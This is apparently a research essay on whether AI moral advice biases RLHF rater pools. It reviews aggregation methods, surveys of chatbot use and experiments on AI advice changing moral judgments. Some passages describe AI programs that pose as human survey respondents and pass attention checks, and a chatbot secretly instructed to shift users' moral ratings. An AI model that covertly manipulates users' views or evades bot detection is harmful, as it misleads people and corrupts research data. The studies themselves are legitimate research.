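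In other cases, raters who hold the minority view are present but outvoted. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied about 20,000 online posts, each of which three crowdworkers had labeled hateful, offensive or normal. When two raters disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, they had highlighted substantially overlapping words as evidence 73% of the time. Most of them had apparently noticed the same thing but had different thresholds for calling it hateful, though with three raters per post, some dissenters may have misread it. On disputed posts, a model trained on majority labels matched the majority about 70% of the time. A model that learned 106 raters' labeling habits separately represented the minority hardly any better, perhaps because it averaged its predictions for those raters at the end.

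Keeping the percentages instead of the majority verdict only partly protects minority answers. If 3% of raters prefer an answer that blames the parents, the reward formula scores it about 3.5 below its rival. Suppose the original model gave both answers equally often. With the penalty strength λ at 0.5, ideal training squares the raters' odds, from 3:97 to about 1:1,000. With λ at 1, the model would reproduce the raters' 3%. Even with λ at 0.5, the model achieves *support preservation*, which means keeping some probability on every answer that people in the population give, but few users would see the rare answer.

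Developers can instead learn a separate reward for each group of raters. In a controlled test without noise, this raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 points to 9.6 (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*). However, a small group may not supply enough ratings for this. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, report that a leading method for protecting the worst-served group does poorly when that group is a minority. Their own method also learns from what the groups have in common.

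Finally, people who hold a view may keep quiet about it. Mill thought social intolerance "roots out no opinions" but leads people to disguise them, especially people who depend on others for their living. Raters are in that position if the company checks how often they agree with one another. A rater who blames the parents may then give the answer she expects the others to give. Her view is then missing from the data, just as if she had never been recruited, but recruiting more people like her won't help if they hide their views too.

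The form of the question can also keep people from expressing their view. If a rater has to choose between an answer that favors the cashier and one that favors the supervisor, she has no way to blame the parents. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, let 20 Malaysians accept as many answers as they liked. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two of the three answers were acceptable to most of the three people who judged them, so picking one winner would have discarded an answer with majority support. The figure is less striking than it sounds, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and independent acceptances at that rate would produce about the same result. It still shows that a forced choice can hide even a popular answer.

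### Choosing the jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed a way to stop majorities from winning by default. Their system predicts how each rater would judge a new item, and the developer decides whose predicted votes count. They built it to detect toxic comments, using a dataset in which 17,280 raters had scored comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4.

The system works much like a film recommender. It combines the text of the comment with what it has learned about the rater and the groups she belongs to, such as her age group or political affiliation. The developer specifies a jury, for example twelve seats with six reserved for women. The system fills the seats at random with raters who fit, predicts each one's score and takes the average. It does this for 100 juries and returns the median result. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse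 the verdict.

Predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that predicts the same score for everyone. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only each rater's group memberships was off by 0.81, so people within a group often disagreed. Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 juries they analyzed gave non-White raters 2.9 times their share in the original dataset, and changed an average of 13.6% of the verdicts on whether a comment was toxic.

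A developer collecting moral ratings could record each rater's AI exposure and reserve seats for people without it. But a jury averages its members' scores, and one critic of the parents among twelve jurors will usually lose, so the developer has to give the critics more seats or report the individual votes along with the verdict. Neither is possible if no critics rated anything. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that the personas researchers give to AI models explain only a small fraction of the variation, which is a reason not to fill the gap with simulated people.

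### Rewarding a model for covering more views

*Overton pluralism* is the aim of having a model present the whole range of views that people hold or find defensible, instead of a single verdict. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society accepts at a given time. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained models to do this.

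Each training question comes with a list of reference perspectives. The model writes its own list, followed by a summary for the user. A second model then measures how similar each perspective in the answer is to each one on the reference list. Two perspectives match if each is the other's closest counterpart and they are similar enough. Each can be used only once, so a vague sentence can't earn credit for several references. The main parts of the reward are

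coverage = matched reference perspectives / all reference perspectives

uniqueness = distinct perspectives in the answer / all perspectives in the answer

Coverage counts five times as much as uniqueness, and there is a small bonus for following the format.

Suppose the reference list for the cashier's case has five perspectives, one of which is that the parents are to blame. A model lists four perspectives, one of which repeats another, and matches three of the five references. Its coverage is 3/5 and its uniqueness is 3/4. If it replaces the repeated perspective with the one that the parents are to blame, its coverage rises to 4/5. It would gain just as much by adding a view that most people hold, because the reward doesn't depend on popularity.

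Fu and colleagues' largest model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 47.2 out of 100 on their test of how well answers express the reference perspectives. When prompted to give many perspectives, the same model without the training scored 27.3, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2. On a separate benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than the trained model, 0.441 to 0.428. Without the uniqueness reward, a smaller model's answers kept getting longer and more repetitive.

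The reference lists are the weak point. An AI model wrote the original perspectives and people reviewed them. Fu and colleagues then used AI again to bring each list up to at least five perspectives. They acknowledge that the lists may lean toward majority values. A minority position missing from the list earns no coverage reward, so this training can preserve only the positions already listed.

### Which rare views deserve a place?

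An answer can be chosen by 3% of raters without anyone believing it, for example if 6% of raters choose between two answers at random. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with *validity*, the proportion of a model's perspectives that people actually support or regard as defensible. A model that lists ten perspectives, including all five on the reference list, has full coverage but a validity of 50%. Chua and colleagues object that a single ranking can't separate valid losing answers from invalid ones, but they don't claim that every losing answer is valid.

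Asking raters for their reasons would expose many accidents and misreadings, but it wouldn't settle what to do with views that are sincere and cruel. Mill would let people argue for any doctrine, however immoral, but that doesn't entitle every doctrine to a place in every answer. A developer can keep a cruel view in the dataset, where researchers can study it, without having the chatbot suggest it to the cashier.

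In jury learning, the developer has to draw that line. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist model, and they want companies to publish the makeup of their juries so that outsiders can challenge it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that averaging is also a choice about whose views count, and proposes that models learn each user's own preferences instead. Mill wrote that "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," and by that standard personalization would be a poor substitute for dissent.

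No method is neutral, but this doesn't show that developers should choose. A representative panel would have a better claim to do so. But if the panel decided by majority vote, the majority would again choose which minority views survive.

The objection that oversampling dissenters makes a sample unrepresentative is easier to answer, at least for surveys, because the results can be weighted. Gallup's 2011 poll on interracial marriage included 376 Black respondents, though its random national sample had reached only 88. With 88 people, the margin of error for Black opinion would have been at least ten points, and the extra interviews reduced it to six. Gallup then weighted Black respondents to their share of the population, so the national figure remained representative.

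A developer could do the same with the parents' critics, provided a random survey has established that they are 3% of the public. The developer would use the weighted ratings to estimate how many people hold the view, and the extra interviews to learn why they hold it. Coyne draws a related distinction between a representative pool, which matches the population's proportions, and a diverse one, which contains a wide range of people. Diversity matters more when developers want to learn about harms that only some people are in a position to notice.

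But if the developer trains on the weighted average, the critics are back at 3% and are outvoted again. To keep their view in the chatbot's answers, the developer has to give it more prominence than its share would justify. The answers then no longer represent the population's views, and the developer shouldn't advertise the chatbot as reflecting public opinion.

Muhumuza and colleagues warn that recruiting the people most affected can also harm them psychologically, because the work involves labeling hateful posts about their own community. They call for fair pay, voluntary participation and mental-health support.

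### Common ground with the other positions

People who want to protect minority positions will often want to recruit the same raters as people who consider exposed raters a distorted sample. If chatbots have talked most people out of a view, recruiters are more likely to find it among those who never asked a chatbot. But people who hold the fourth position don't object to exposed raters as such, and would welcome one who holds a rare view.

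This position is also compatible with the second position's count of what people think today. If support for an apology fell from 15% to 3% because people had changed their minds, 3% would be the correct figure, and Mill would accept that the change might be progress. The two positions would conflict only if the developer then dropped the minority view.

Considered judgment requires dissenters, because participants in a deliberative poll are supposed to meet people who disagree with them. But if organizers form groups of 13 at random, only about a third of the groups will include anyone who blames the parents. The briefing can include the critics' case, but Mill would want participants to hear it from someone who believes it. Groups that used the Habermas Machine also tended to become less divided, so a defender of the fourth position would keep participants' opinions from before the deliberation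 as well as after it.

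## Are raters more exposed to AI than the public?

AI advice biases a rater pool only if it has reached raters and the public unequally or affected them differently. In the running example, 90% of raters and 50% of the public had taken AI advice. Those figures were invented, and researchers have measured only some of the real ones.

### How many people take moral advice from AI

The best figures for the public come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. It found that 49% use chatbots and 24% use them daily. In the summer of 2024, 33% said they had ever used one, though Pew worded the question slightly differently then.

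Fewer people ask chatbots about personal matters. In the same survey, 20% said they use them for medical advice and 10% for emotional support or advice. Moral advice isn't among the uses Pew listed and doesn't fit clearly under any of them. If the cashier asks a chatbot whether she was wrong to involve her parents, she might call that emotional support or looking something up. Someone else who reports using a chatbot for emotional support may have wanted comfort after a breakup and received no moral judgment.

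The closest figure on the public's use of AI for moral advice is probably in NPR's *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons* (2026), which reports an August 2026 Ipsos poll of 1,011 US adults. About 6% had sought spiritual guidance from AI, and nearly seven in ten AI users said they never would. Only some of this guidance is moral. A construction worker in Florida asked AI about a passage in Isaiah on people who call evil good, and learned from the answer about choosing between good and evil, but a woman in Virginia asked how to bless a broom before hanging it above a door.

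People also encounter AI's moral framing without asking for it. According to Pew Research Center, 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% aren't sure whether they do. Someone who searches "is it wrong to eat octopus" may read a summary that puts some moral considerations ahead of others. The exposed share of the public could therefore be around one in ten if only deliberate requests for advice count, and well over half if search summaries count too.

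Exposure varies a great deal with age. In the full version of *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report that 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 61% of those aged 30 to 49, 42% of those aged 50 to 64, and 23% of those 65 and older. One in five adults under 30 turn to chatbots for emotional support or advice, twice the national figure. Overall chatbot use also rises with income, from 41% in the lowest of three tiers to 66% in the highest, but differs little between Republicans and Democrats.

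The public may not catch up with heavy users soon. About seven in ten people who don't use chatbots told Pew they were unlikely to start within a year, and only 5% thought it highly likely. But these predictions could be wrong, and the share of people who use chatbots has risen by about 16 points since 2024.

### Exposure by moral outlook

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) surveyed two samples of about 350 Americans each and found that more religious people sought moral advice from chatbots more often. Participants answered "How often do you seek moral advice from an AI chatbot?" on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). They also reported how often they prayed and attended services, and the researchers averaged these two answers into a score for religious practice. This score had a correlation of 0.31 with seeking AI moral advice in the first sample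 and 0.33 in the second. Among people of similar age, education, income and politics, one more point of religious practice went with about 0.3 more points on the chatbot scale.

The relationship is modest, with religious practice accounting for only about a tenth of the variation. It seems to arise mostly because religious people seek moral advice from many sources. When Zheng and colleagues controlled for how often people consulted 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI, much of the link disappeared. Greater trust in AI as a moral authority explained a smaller part of the link, and a belief that morality is objective explained almost none of it.

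These results count against the earlier guess that people who take a family quarrel to their priest do so instead of asking a chatbot. They may well do both. If so, a developer who excluded everyone who had taken AI moral advice would lose a disproportionate number of devout raters.

Unequal exposure can also reduce support for some minority views more than others. Suppose 30% of devout adults but 10% of everyone else have asked a chatbot for moral advice, and half of the askers who hold a certain rare view abandon it because of the advice. If 3% of adults initially hold that view and all of them are devout, its share falls to 2.55%. If none are devout, it falls only to 2.85%. These numbers are invented, and chatbots may not argue against devout views at all. Zheng and colleagues also recruited participants through Prolific, and a devout person who takes online surveys for money may be more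 comfortable with chatbots than one who doesn't.

### How often raters use AI during the task

Researchers have studied AI use during tasks much more closely, but their estimates range from 1% to 84%. For one of the earliest estimates, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (*Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts and used a classifier to detect AI-written text. Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Mechanical Turk and Prolific. They flagged people who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it.

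*Hybrid Panels* (Romberg, Gummer and colleagues, 2026) used self-reports from 1,201 Prolific workers in Germany. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) also used self-reports, along with the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. The researchers matched these histories with the workers' records of 712,930 submissions and looked for chats that had supplied an answer during a study. The table also includes a figure from 2024 that both Sean Westwood and Xu and Malkin cite.

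| Who and when | What counted as AI use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | Summaries that a classifier attributed to AI | 33–46% |
| Prolific, 2024 | People who said they used AI for open-ended answers | 34% |
| Prolific, summer 2025 | People flagged for pasting or admitting AI use | 8% |
| Mechanical Turk, summer 2025 | People flagged for pasting or admitting AI use | 83.7% |
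| Prolific in Germany, June 2026 | People who said they use AI to write or choose answers | 6% |
| Prolific, July 2026 | People who said they had ever used AI for a study | 11% |
| Weekly ChatGPT users on Prolific, 2022–2026 | People whose chats had ever supplied an answer | 68% |
| Weekly ChatGPT users on Prolific, 2022–2026 | Submissions for which a chat had supplied an answer | 1% |

The platform makes a large difference. Xu and Malkin used identical surveys and entry requirements on both, so the gap between 8% and 83.7% must come mostly from who was answering. Each sample had only about 50 people, and 41% of those on Mechanical Turk had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together. Even so, a developer who recruits on Mechanical Turk today has little reason to assume that most answers come from unaided people.

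AI use also depends on the task. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West chose summarizing medical abstracts partly because it is tedious for people but easy for a chatbot. Their estimate of 33–46% comes from only 46 summaries and depends on how confident the classifier had to be. Clicking on the better of two answers takes less effort, so raters have less to gain from using AI. But some people use it for simple questions too. Of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, 53% included help with a choice, rating or other fixed format, and 55% included help with personal responses such as attitudes or evaluations.

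Some of the spread depends on whether light editing counts as AI use. In the German survey, 6% of workers used AI to produce or pick answers, about a fifth used it only for minor changes to their wording, and 73% didn't use it. Including the light editors would raise the figure from 6% to 27%, not far from the 34% in 2024.

The last two rows of the table differ because one counts people and the other counts submissions. The 408 workers had made about 1,750 submissions each, so it isn't surprising that most had used ChatGPT for at least one. Only 13.5% had used it for 2% or more, and 21 people made 64% of the assisted submissions.

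It's harder to reconcile the 68% with the 11% who admitted AI use in the general survey. In a follow-up, 63% of Prolific workers said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. If the 408 were typical of such users, at least 43% of all workers should have used AI for a study at some point. Fear of admitting it doesn't seem to explain the difference. Sehgal and colleagues gave another group lists of statements and asked only how many were true, so nobody had to reveal whether they had used AI. By comparing lists with and without the AI statement, they estimated that 14% had used AI, not clearly more than the 11%. Perhaps people forget a single question they asked ChatGPT two years ago, or the people who donated their histories were unusual.

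For a moral rating, the share of affected submissions matters most. If AI supplied 1% of the answers to a yes-or-no question, it can't have moved the average by more than one percentage point, even if it reversed all of them. So AI use during tasks is probably a minor source of error on Prolific, unless some of the few heavy users supply much of a dataset.

### The argument over AI respondents

Researchers also disagree about whether a person is answering at all. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that completes surveys as an invented person, remembers its earlier answers and makes plausible typos. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human. The trials show that a program can pass as a respondent,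 but Westwood acknowledges that nobody has precisely measured how often this happens.

Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, led the study mentioned earlier that flagged very few responses as non-human except on Mechanical Turk. According to Retraction Watch, Prolific's detector identified all 125 AI-completed surveys in a test and flagged none of the 124 human ones. The AI surveys came from well-known chatbots and an agent Prolific had built, so the test doesn't show that the detector would catch a program designed to evade it. Gordon suspects that most of the responses flagged in the study came from older scripted bots, because those responses were poor, whereas modern chatbots outperformed people on nearly every measure.

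Prolific has a commercial interest in the result. It paid for the study and employs two of the authors, and a third used to advise the company. Rothschild and colleagues disclose similar ties in their reply to Westwood, since Gordon is a co-author and Rothschild is a former adviser. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply in May 2026. Westwood hasn't released the code for the program used in that paper, so outsiders can't check it, and they can't check Prolific's detector either.

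The ChatGPT histories are better evidence than either side had, at least about people who use AI for help, because they don't depend on Prolific's detector or on anyone's honesty. They support the view that such help is rare on Prolific. They can't show how many accounts are run entirely by programs, because a program is unlikely to submit a chat history.

Settling this dispute still wouldn't account for advice that raters absorbed before the task. Xu and Malkin cite research showing that people increasingly use words that chatbots use often, such as "delve." They cite it because this makes AI-written answers harder to detect, and they didn't measure whether people had also absorbed chatbots' opinions.

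### Comparing raters with the public

Separate surveys suggest that raters use chatbots more than the public does, though nobody seems to have asked a rater pool and a representative sample the same question at the same time. General chatbot use is a rough proxy for exposure to AI moral advice, since people who use chatbots more have more chances to receive it.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 81% of 1,725 US Prolific participants used conversational AI at least occasionally. The closest surveys of the public, both by Pew Research Center, found that 33% had ever used a chatbot (2024) and 34% had ever used ChatGPT (2025). "Conversational AI" may cover more than "chatbot" does, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

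The difference looks smaller in 2026. In September, a follow-up survey of 500 Prolific workers by Sehgal and colleagues found that 32% used ChatGPT daily, compared with 24% of US adults who used any chatbot daily in February. It also found that 63% of the workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, more than the 49% of US adults who used any chatbot at all. These comparisons are loose because most of the workers probably lived in the UK, and they answered seven months later.

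Age explains part of the difference. Romberg and colleagues caution that people recruited through Prolific tend to be young, left-leaning and highly educated. A third of Americans under 50 use chatbots daily, about the same share as on Prolific. But 63% of Americans under 50 use chatbots at all, the same as the share of Prolific workers who use ChatGPT every week. Prolific workers therefore seem more likely than other people their age to use chatbots weekly, though perhaps not daily.

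A gap of this size might have very little effect on moral ratings. Suppose 10% of the public seek moral advice from AI and raters are a third more likely to do so, in line with the figures for daily use. About 13% of raters would be exposed. If the advice moves people's views by ten points, as in the running example, the bias is about a third of a point. The bias could reach four points if reading search summaries counts as exposure and every rater reads them, compared with 60% of the public. But a search summary is unlikely to move anyone's views as far as a conversation would, so the lower figure seems more realistic for people who do occasional rating work.

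Raters who judge chatbot answers for a living are exposed to AI moral advice through their work. Someone who has compared 500 pairs of answers about family quarrels has read a thousand pieces of such advice, even if she never uses a chatbot at home. Questions about personal chatbot use would miss this exposure, which could be nearly universal among these raters.

### A survey that would measure the gap

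To measure the gap directly, a researcher would have to ask a developer's actual raters and a representative sample of the public the same questions in the same month. The question Zheng and colleagues used is a good start. Anyone can use their published data to count how many of their 695 Prolific participants answered "never", then put the same question to a panel like Pew's.

But some people won't think of what they ask a chatbot as a request for moral advice. The cashier might say she never asks AI for it, yet remember asking a chatbot whether she had been unfair to her sister. It would be better to ask whether people have used a chatbot in the past year to decide who was right in a quarrel or what they owed somebody. The survey should also ask about search summaries on moral questions and, for raters, how many AI answers on such questions they have judged. Questions about age and religion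 would show whether people with some moral outlooks are more exposed than others.

Such a survey wouldn't need to be large. With 1,000 people in each group and exposure near 10%, the estimated gap would usually be within about three percentage points of the true one. If advice moves views by ten points, a three-point error in the gap changes the estimated bias by only 0.3 points.

Memory seems to be a bigger problem than sample size, given the mismatch between what Prolific workers reported and what their chat histories contained. Researchers could avoid relying on memory by searching donated histories for moral advice given before a task, rather than for chats during one. They would need histories from the public as well as from raters, and many people will refuse to share them. Of the 2,884 Prolific workers who qualified to donate their ChatGPT histories to the project that Sehgal and colleagues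 drew on, only 767 did.

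## Does AI advice change moral judgments, and for how long?

The bias in a rater pool depends on how many people AI advice reaches and how far it moves their views. In the running example, advice lowered support for an apology by ten percentage points. Nobody seems to have measured its effect on a case like the cashier's, but experiments with other dilemmas have found shifts of that size and larger, and much of the change remained two weeks later. It is much less clear whether everyday advice moves most people in the same direction.

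### Pushing a stranger off a bridge

Many of the experiments use the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the bridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the stranger.

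Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, tested whether its advice influences people's verdicts on trolley cases. They first asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got answers both for and against. They then showed one of these answers to each of 1,851 US residents, attributed it to either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor", and asked for a verdict on one of two trolley cases.

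In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, the same researchers later tested whether ChatGPT's influence depended on its arguments. They used only the bridge case and removed the arguments from half of the answers, leaving just a recommendation. They analyzed 1,269 people's verdicts. The table gives the share who thought it right to push the stranger.

| Experiment and adviser | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
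|---|---|---|
| 2023, ChatGPT with reasons | 63% | 25% |
| 2023, "moral advisor" with reasons | 72% | 17% |
| Follow-up, ChatGPT with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| Follow-up, ChatGPT without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| Follow-up, "moral advisor" with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| Follow-up, "moral advisor" without reasons | 78% | 19% |

The advice made a large difference in every row. In the follow-up, the reasons and the adviser's name made no clear difference. *Justification optional*, the published version of the follow-up, suggests that people welcome advice as an easy way out of a dilemma.

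These gaps probably overstate the effect on a typical reader. In 2023, Krügel and colleagues analyzed only the 767 people (41%) who could later say what the advice was and who gave it. That makes sense for a test of advice that people have taken in, but people also skim chatbots' answers outside of studies. If the advice had no effect on the other 59%, the 38-point gap for ChatGPT would be about 16 points in the full sample.

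Neither experiment included a group without advice, so the gaps show how much two advised groups differed, not how far the advice had moved either one. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) included such a group in Japan. Among 111 people who got no advice, 50.5% approved of diverting the trolley and 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger. Another 1,814 people received advice from ChatGPT or an expert on one of four questions, including the two trolley cases. The advice changed verdicts in the switch case but made no clear difference in the bridge case, where the American effects had been large.

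With about 113 people per group, Ikeda could have missed a ten-point shift, but a 38-point gap should have been obvious. Ikeda suggests that logical advice may do little against the strong feelings that pushing someone arouses, or that Japanese participants were harder to persuade. Either way, a developer can't assume that an effect found in one country or dilemma will hold in another.

### Everyday dilemmas and the value of reasons

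*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested everyday choices between self-interest and altruism, because people are more likely to ask a chatbot about a selfish roommate than about a trolley problem. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI advisers but found both equally persuasive. In a second study, a chatbot that had just given inappropriate, off-topic advice was as persuasive as one that had given sensible advice. In a third study, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons, though absurd reasons may have made advice less persuasive.

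*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) found similar results with twenty everyday dilemmas. Both altruistic and egoistic advice changed people's decisions, and it didn't matter whether the adviser was human or AI. In another of Wolff's studies, people received advice after they had decided, and many changed their minds when the advice opposed their decision.

Reasons did matter in one experiment. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted Solomon Asch's classic studies of group pressure, in which people often agreed with a unanimous group that was plainly wrong. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas. Some participants answered alone, and some heard six actors answer on a video call. Others heard a recorded synthetic voice that they believed was an AI but that a researcher controlled. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors or the voice gave answers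 that went against accepted norms.

When the AI added a sentence or two of ethical reasoning to its answer, it influenced people about as much as the human majority did. On an index where lower scores mean more conformity, participants averaged 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave only its answer. The groups had only about 40 people each, so the true difference between the human majority and the AI that gave reasons could be fairly large.

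Reasons may have mattered here because the AI's answers were unusual. In interviews, people who had heard only its verdict often concluded that the AI was poorly trained. A verdict without reasons is less likely to look like a malfunction in the bridge case, because thoughtful people defend both sides.

Participants also wrote down their answers privately. With the human majority, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, but with the reasoning AI only 2.6% did. Most agreement with the majority was therefore only public, while people who agreed with the AI nearly always did so in private too. Raters also work in private, so AI advice may be more likely than group pressure to affect their ratings.

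### Do people notice the influence?

In the 2023 trolley experiment, 80% of participants said they would have given the same verdict without the advice. That figure may be about right, although Krügel and colleagues take it as a sign that people underestimate the advice's influence. Suppose half the participants hear ChatGPT argue for pushing and half hear it argue against, and 63% of the first group and 25% of the second approve of pushing. Whatever share would have approved without advice, the advice must have changed the verdicts of at least 19% of participants, half the 38-point gap. If it changed no more than that, the other 81% could truthfully say that it made no difference.

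The verdicts people said they would have given without advice are better evidence. In three of the four comparisons, these hypothetical verdicts differed with the advice people had read by about as much as their real verdicts did. If participants could tell how the advice had affected them, the hypothetical verdicts would have been similar whichever advice they had read, so people seem to have mistaken the advice for their own opinion. They were also more likely to suspect that others had been influenced than that they themselves had, since only 67% thought the other participants would have given the same verdict without advice.

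Some people in Russia who followed the reasoning AI's advice also felt that the decision was entirely their own. One said that the AI had made the right position clearer but that "the authorship was mine."

A developer therefore can't find the affected raters just by asking them whether AI has changed their views. It could estimate the average effect by giving randomly chosen raters different advice and comparing their later ratings, but this wouldn't measure the effect of advice they received at home.

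### Two weeks later

The best evidence on how long these changes last comes from Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They built two chatbots. One argued from deontological principles, on which an act's rightness depends on moral rules such as not killing, and the other from utilitarian principles, on which it depends on the act's effect on everyone's well-being. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, chosen at random, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone.

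In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm overall, so the two principles conflict. In the other half, the benefit is too small to justify the harm on either principle. Comparing the two halves gives separate scores for utilitarian inclination (U) and deontological inclination (D):

U = share of acts rejected when the benefit is small − share rejected when it is large

D = share of acts rejected when the benefit is large / (1 − U)

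Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts with a small benefit and six of the ten with a large benefit has a U of 0.3 and a D of 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. Lyu and colleagues put the scores on a common scale with an average of about 0 and a standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ, of about 1. The table shows the average score for the inclination each chatbot promoted, with the standard deviation in parentheses.

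| Chatbot | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | −0.23 (0.87) | 0.60 (0.84) | 0.37 (0.94) |
| Utilitarian | −0.24 (0.78) | 0.60 (0.95) | 0.44 (1.05) |

About 72% of the deontological shift and 81% of the utilitarian shift remained after two weeks. Assignment to the chatbots was random, so a general change in mood or attention can't explain why the groups diverged. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier verdicts without adopting the principle behind them.

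A second experiment with 274 Americans, including a group that used no chatbot, confirmed the immediate effects. It also suggested that moral advice can affect views on subjects the chatbot never raised. People who talked to the deontological chatbot became more deontological, and this shift was associated with less support for ten of eleven new policies, such as mandatory vaccination and compulsory organ donation. These estimates assume that nothing else explains the link between the shift and the lower support. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect.

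The persuasion experiment in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* is smaller and harder to interpret. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people with an average age of 23 rated the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After rating each act, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot had hidden instructions to change their rating, arguing for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, it chatted about neutral topics such as cats and dogs.

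Of the 47 people who returned two weeks later, 26 had experienced persuasion toward both leniency and strictness. When the chatbot had urged leniency, their average rating fell from 7.49 to 7.10 right after the conversation and was 6.97 at the follow-up. When it had urged strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and was 4.67 at the follow-up. Ratings after neutral conversations barely changed.

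The abstract describes the effect as strengthening over the two weeks, but the evidence for this is weak. The further changes after the conversation were not statistically significant. Extreme ratings also tend to become less extreme later without any persuasion (regression to the mean). The main comparison obscures this because its control ratings mix high and low scores. When the researchers looked only at control acts first rated above 5, those ratings also fell over the two weeks, and the chatbot's effect was smaller against this fairer control. The paper also gives its largest standardized effect as 2.069 in the abstract and 2.269 in the text.

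The evidence that participants didn't notice the persuasion is also indirect. They found the persuasive chatbot about as likable and convincing as the neutral one, but they could have done so even if they realized it was designed to change their minds.

Nobody seems to have followed moral judgments for more than two weeks after AI advice. Landes and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which conversations with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the reduction had not changed significantly two months later. This result may not apply to moral judgments, because conspiracy theories are factual claims, and a person who learns why one is false has a reason to keep rejecting it.

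Changes in moral views may be easier to reverse. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, robots' advice changed people's choices for a while, but they often went back when they heard alternative input. A rater who asks a chatbot about a quarrel and then talks it over with friends may go back in the same way. But regular users may get similar advice again before the effect of the last conversation has faded. In *Tailored to you*, participants became slightly more likely to take a chatbot's advice with each session.

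### Moving people together or in different directions

A lasting change in individual judgments doesn't necessarily distort a rater pool. Suppose the raters start out as a representative sample and then all take AI advice that the public never receives. Each rater's view shifts by some amount, up or down, so that

average after = average before + average shift

variance after = variance before + variance of the shifts + 2 × covariance of original views and shifts

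AI advice distorts the average rating when raters tend to shift in the same direction, but not when as many move up as down by similar amounts. Even if the average stays the same, the spread of opinion shrinks when people with high ratings tend to move down and people with low ratings tend to move up, provided the negative covariance between original ratings and shifts is large enough to outweigh the variance of the shifts. Shifts that depend on people's earlier views can also distort the percentage of raters who give each answer.

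The Hong Kong chatbot had instructions to produce the second kind of distortion. The gap between the average ratings for the two kinds of act narrowed from 4.3 points at the first rating to 2.3 at the follow-up, though regression to the mean probably explains part of this. With equal numbers of high and low ratings, the overall average would have risen by only half a point. Ordinary chatbots don't receive a user's rating with instructions to push against it. The experiment therefore shows that moral judgments can change, but not that everyday advice would move a pool of raters in one direction.

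*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) has a similar limitation. Participants read AI arguments against their own verdicts, and 32% reversed their judgment in the switch case and 37% in the bridge case. If a third of the people on each side changed their minds, support for a minority view would rise from 15% to 38%, because more people would join the minority than leave it. A chatbot that argued against everyone's views would move opinion toward an even split and make rare views look common.

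By contrast, each of Lyu and colleagues' chatbots moved its users in a common direction, raising their average by more than 0.8. The standard deviation stayed about the same with one chatbot and grew with the other. If raters had used either chatbot and the public had not, the pool would misrepresent the public's average, but a developer who checked only how much the raters disagreed would find nothing wrong. Whether real chatbots also narrow the range of views is a separate question.

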